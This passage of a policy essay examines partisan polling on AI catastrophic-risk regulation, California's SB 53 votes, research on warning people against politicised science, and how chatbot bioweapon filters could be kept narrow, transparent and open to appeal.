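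*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) used a similar approach with vaccines. It randomly gave people information about a new vaccine, misinformation, or misinformation followed by a correction, to test whether partisan differences come from how people process information or from cues. An AI version could ask about content moderation several weeks beforehand, so that the question wouldn't suggest a connection. It could then ask about the danger again a month later to see whether any doubt had lasted.

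Even a clear result would show only how people react when they read that a safety rule restricts speech, not how many Americans already believe that such rules do. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask a random sample what they think "AI safety" means before mentioning safety rules or speech restrictions.

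## Does keeping safety rules apart from speech rules hold support in both parties?

In 2026, large majorities of both parties' voters supported rules aimed only at catastrophic AI risk. But most of these voters had not yet heard their leaders argue against a particular rule, and lawmakers' votes show that even a narrow bill can lose support in either party. No pollster seems to have asked about the same rule with and without a speech provision, so there is only indirect evidence that keeping safety rules apart from speech rules helps.

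### What voters in each party support

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The table uses figures from its *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording of each question.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | 84% | 83% | 1 point |
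| Guardrails against bioweapons and loss of control, rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 points |
| Safety tests before release, required by law | 72% | 72% | 0 points |
| Required government review, rather than voluntary review | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| Government testing for national security risks | 56% | 65% | −9 points |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 points |

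With roughly 350 Democrats and 340 Republicans, gaps of up to about 7 points could be due to chance. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report on the same survey, calls the partisan differences "negligible" and says the widest was 11 points, on export controls. That description fits the results for the off switch and testing, but the gap on a temporary ban was 17 points. A ban would restrict companies the most and has nothing to do with speech, so dislike of regulation explains that gap better than fear of censorship does.

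The gap between the parties also changed with how AIPI described the same idea. When AIPI told respondents that White House officials were considering a formal safety review for advanced models, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported it. When another question compared such a review to the one for new drugs, without mentioning the White House, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans preferred the safety review to lighter oversight. Democrats may have been reacting to Trump's White House, although the two questions also offered different choices.

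AIPI campaigns for AI regulation, so it benefits when politicians believe regulation is popular. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports 81% support for guardrails in states with competitive Senate races. AIPI publishes its questions, and many of them include an opponent's argument. But it recruits volunteers from online panels, and it chooses which arguments people hear.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another group that campaigns for AI rules, had the polling company Morning Consult interview 750 Republican voters in May. According to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies and 12% wanted no testing standards. 81% would let the government delay a release if experts found a serious biological or cyber threat.

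ARI credited an idea to Trump in several of its questions, which probably raised Republican support. In another, it asked people to choose between a safety review like the one for new medicines, government approval before release, and "neither". The 91% who chose one of the first two might have included people who wanted only light regulation, since there was no milder option.

Polls without an advocacy sponsor also found broad agreement. In a Fox News survey from May, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted regulation to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026). Earlier in the year, majorities in both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Neither question was about catastrophe, though, so people may have had scams or lost jobs in mind.

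The parties disagreed more when Fox asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. About six in ten Democrats chose to coordinate, while a similar share of Republicans chose to act independently. When AIPI asked whether people supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, the parties differed by only 6 points. AIPI's question mentioned nuclear and aviation agreements as models and did not offer acting independently as an option.

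### Why agreement can fade

The 86% support for an off switch came from a question that mentioned no costs or opponents. When AIPI asked about a bill requiring safety tests and added that opponents thought it would slow innovation and give the government too much control, support was 71%. The two questions covered different proposals, so the opponents' argument may not explain the whole gap.

The opponents in AIPI's survey complained of red tape, lost innovation, foreign influence and government power over companies, but none called a rule censorship. The survey therefore can't show whether Republicans would still support testing if a politician they trust called it censorship, which is the question the censorship explanation raises.

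Republican support for a familiar rule, requiring the measles vaccine in schools, fell by 27 points in six years. It started at about the level of Republican support for AI guardrails today. Opinions on AI rules may be even easier to change, because few voters rank AI among their most important issues and few have had a reason to defend a particular rule.

Trump has now given Republicans an alternative to required testing. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 he announced that AI companies had agreed to police themselves through voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls. The ARI and AIPI surveys both came before that agreement. Trump had already signed an order on 2 June seeking voluntary action from developers, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats,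 Republicans feel about AI?*, but a week later 62% of Republicans still preferred required review. Many of them may not have heard of the order.

His "hoax" posts did not end support for guardrails either. In the late September Quinnipiac poll that Claims Journal describes, 91% of Americans thought it was at least somewhat important for the country to establish them. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample, at least 70% of Republicans must have agreed, even if everyone who disagreed was a Republican. But people who support "guardrails" can be satisfied with voluntary ones.

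### How lawmakers voted on narrow and broad bills

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is the best-known American law that deals mainly with catastrophic AI risk. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) puts the law's threshold for catastrophe at serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state, and let employees report dangers without punishment, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The law does not regulate the opinions a chatbot expresses.

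The California senate passed an early version of Scott Wiener's bill 37 to 0 in May 2025, with votes from all ten Republicans (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The vote suggests that a narrow bill can win support from both parties, but the senators were not voting on the final law. In July, Wiener proposed adding requirements for AI companies to be more open about their models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

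The amended bill got less support. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records a vote of 59 to 7 in the state assembly that September, with at least four Republicans in favour. The senate then approved the assembly's changes by 29 to 8, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). The summary doesn't name the voters, but the senate had only ten Republicans, so most of them may have switched to voting no. The amendments had added duties for companies, not speech rules, which again suggests that opponents disliked regulation.

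Republicans elsewhere have proposed similar rules. The Carnegie Endowment describes a bill by Sarah Lightner, a Republican state representative in Michigan, that would protect whistleblowers and require developers to be transparent and undergo outside audits. The audit requirement goes further than SB 53, which lost its own requirement for independent audits before it passed.

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, shows that a narrow scope can also lose Democratic support. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom in 2024 asking him to veto it. According to The New Republic, they complained that it focused on "hypothetical existential risks" while largely ignoring misinformation, discrimination and other present harms. Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism", since the bill did not stop anyone from passing other laws. The article suggests that technology companies' money may have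 influenced the signers, so the letter may not show how much they cared about the bill's narrow scope.

Colorado passed a broader law, which covers AI used in important decisions about health care, education, jobs and the like. In late 2025, Trump drafted an order against state AI laws that attacked both Colorado's law and California's SB 53, but for different reasons. According to The New Republic, the draft said Colorado's law could "force AI models to embed DEI in their programming", and called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". SB 53 seems to have avoided the cultural complaint because it leaves out bias, but the draft still attacked it as a burden.

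In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to protect the states' power to regulate AI, but the vote is little help in comparing support for the two kinds of law because it protected narrow and broad laws alike. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the Republicans who first objected to the proposed ban on state laws worried about fake videos, jobs and states' rights. Their reasons did not include catastrophe, so the vote doesn't show whether they would support a law limited to it.

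### Can a warning protect an issue?

If politicians are likely to call a safety rule censorship, its supporters could warn people beforehand. The political scientists Bolsen and Druckman tested this approach in a 2015 study of two technologies, fracking for gas and carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes with possible uses in energy. They define politicising science as emphasising its normal uncertainty to cast doubt on what scientists agree on.

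*Counteracting the Politicization of Science* (Bolsen, 2018) reports results for 2,484 Americans. Each was randomly assigned to one of six versions, then rated their support for one of the technologies from 1 to 7.

| What people read | Support for fracking | Support for carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| No scientific information | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Scientific information | 5.93 | 6.06 |
| Politicised scientific information | 2.02 | 2.40 |
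| A warning, then the politicised information | 5.56 | 5.39 |
| The politicised information, then a correction | 3.72 | 4.00 |
| The same with encouragement to be accurate | 4.71 | 4.60 |

When the scientific information was politicised, people ended up less supportive than those who had read nothing. A warning beforehand restored about 90% of the lost support for fracking and 82% for nanotubes. A correction afterwards restored less than half in both cases, though it worked better when the researchers encouraged people to form an accurate opinion.

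Bolsen and Druckman found that warnings failed on climate change, which already divided the parties. In July 2014 they surveyed 924 Democrats and Republicans, including people who leaned towards a party. Among Republicans who knew less about politics and energy, reading that scientists agree raised average belief in human-caused warming from 4.1 to 4.7 on the study's scale. The average was 3.8 among those who also read a claim that politicised the science, and adding a warning did not change it. Less informed Democrats showed a similar pattern. None of the messages clearly changed the minds of well-informed Republicans.

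These groups were small, but the two studies suggest that a warning works best before people associate the issue with a party. For AI, that would be a reason to explain soon that a rule on weapons testing does not restrict political opinions, rather than wait for someone to call it censorship. It may already be late to do this, given the gap that opened in 2026.

The method may not transfer well to AI. Scientists agree much less about the chance of an AI catastrophe than about the causes of global warming, so it would be dishonest to warn people that doubt about that chance distorts settled science. The charge of censorship is also mostly a claim about what a rule does, and the fracking and nanotube experiments did not test claims of that kind. A party leader is the most likely person to make the charge, but Bolsen listed messages from partisan sources as a subject for later research.

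### The advice to safety advocates, and the objections

To keep catastrophic risk from becoming partisan, people who work on it have suggested, among other ideas, replacing the ambiguous term "AI safety" with something more specific, such as "preventing AI-made bioweapons". The British and American governments similarly dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. When AIPI described the American institute to poll respondents as evaluating threats like cyberattacks and bioweapons, 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans wanted Congress to make it permanent.

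Security language, however, can reduce support among Democrats. Their support was 9 points lower than Republicans' for government testing for national security risks and 11 points lower for export controls. Most Republicans chose "safety" over innovation in the September poll, so that word may not need replacing. Explaining what a rule does is probably more useful than renaming it.

Another suggestion is to recruit conservative messengers. The vaccine experiments partly support this, though Trump's endorsement helped in some and did harm in another. A messenger from one party can also put off the other, as Democrats' answers about the White House plan may show. Naming one politician from each party might avoid this. When AIPI described a bill to protect AI whistleblowers as the work of Republican senator Chuck Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons, 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans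 supported it. But AIPI didn't ask anyone about the bill without the names, so it may have been just as popular without them.

Some advocates favour a populist message that rich technology executives are gambling with everyone's lives and can't be trusted. It could appeal to Republicans who resent these companies for deleting posts. In ARI's poll, 82% of Republicans agreed that "Big Tech" companies should not be allowed to police themselves. But attacks on "elites" may sound to liberals like their opponents' rhetoric, and so make AI risk look like a Republican cause. Bernie Sanders has long attacked billionaires without putting off the left, which suggests that it matters whom a campaign attacks. A campaign against executives appeals to more people than one that also attacks scientists and civil servants.

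The most contested advice is to leave bias and misinformation out of laws on catastrophic risk. This could mean abandoning people AI is already harming, such as qualified job applicants rejected by biased software. Politicians have limited time, and a campaign about extinction could take attention and money away from these harms. Conservatives' dislike of a cause is also a poor reason to stop protecting people, and if advocates drop whatever one party attacks, that party has an incentive to attack more.

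Separate laws address part of this objection. The New Republic notes that California already has laws on deceptive AI in elections, sexual images made without consent, and discrimination in employment. Someone can support those laws and SB 53 without combining them in one bill. This works only if lawmakers pass the other laws, so advocates of a narrow bill on catastrophe would be more convincing if they didn't oppose protections against other harms.

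Rules against "bias" can also apply to either speech or decisions. A rule about how a chatbot describes immigration affects speech, while a rule that a hospital's software must not give Black patients worse care affects a decision. Conservatives who object to the chatbot rule have less reason to object to the hospital rule. Trump's complaint about Colorado's law blurred this distinction, which shows that careful drafting can't stop someone from misdescribing a law.

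### When a safety rule is a speech rule

Some safety rules are also speech rules. A rule that makes a chatbot refuse to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen restricts speech to prevent a catastrophe, even if it is called "security." Advocates who promise that no safety measure will ever limit what an AI says are promising too much, and one refused biology question could discredit them.

Most voters would probably accept this limit. In AIPI's survey, most people in both parties preferred guardrails that explicitly included preventing the use of AI to create bioweapons. But AIPI did not tell respondents that a chatbot would have to refuse some questions, including some from students and doctors.

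How many innocent questions a safety filter blocks depends on the filter, but when attackers are rare, most of the people blocked by even an accurate filter will be innocent. As an invented example, suppose people ask a chatbot a million biology questions in a day, and ten come from someone who wants to make a weapon. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop nine dangerous questions and about 10,000 innocent ones. If many innocent people are refused without an explanation, some will suspect a political motive.

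A narrow rule would reduce errors and suspicion. It could cover only practical instructions for making, strengthening or spreading agents that could kill large numbers of people. A chatbot could then discuss whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, whether vaccines are safe or whether governments should fund risky virus research, but it would refuse to give steps for making a virus spread more easily. The laboratory question matters because, for several months in 2021, Facebook removed claims that COVID-19 was man-made, so conservatives have a recent reason to fear that a rule about biology will expand to cover opinions.

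If companies published their rules, outsiders could check whether their scope had grown. A company could state which subjects it blocks, how many requests it refuses and how often it finds that a refusal was wrong. Researchers could also ask the chatbot matched political questions from the left and the right to see whether the biology filter affected either. But a company can't publish everything, because a detailed list of blocked techniques would help an attacker get around the filter.

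SB 53 makes a similar compromise. It requires the largest developers to publish their general plans, but it keeps incident reports and some risk assessments out of public records. This protects sensitive information, but a citizen who suspects abuse must trust the officials who read those documents. An independent auditor with access to the confidential material could help, particularly if both parties helped choose the auditor.

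Appeals would help people whom a filter wrongly blocks. Colorado's law gives people a chance to have a human review some important AI decisions, and a chatbot company could offer something similar. A vaccine researcher could prove where they work and get access to material that the public can't see. A student without a laboratory might still be refused, but could get a reason and a person to complain to. The company would have to answer quickly, since an appeal that takes a month wouldn't help someone with an essay due that week. It would also have to collect personal information that some users won't want to give.

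It also matters who makes the final decision. If the government orders the refusal, a user could challenge it in court as a restriction on speech, but officials would gain a power that a later administration might try to widen. If the company decides, the government has less control over speech, but the user may have nowhere to appeal beyond the company. A law could leave individual refusals to companies, require them to explain their rules and hear appeals, and forbid officials from asking for refusals on political subjects. This would give each party some protection against the other's officials, though both would still have to trust someone to decide which biology questions are too dangerous to answer.
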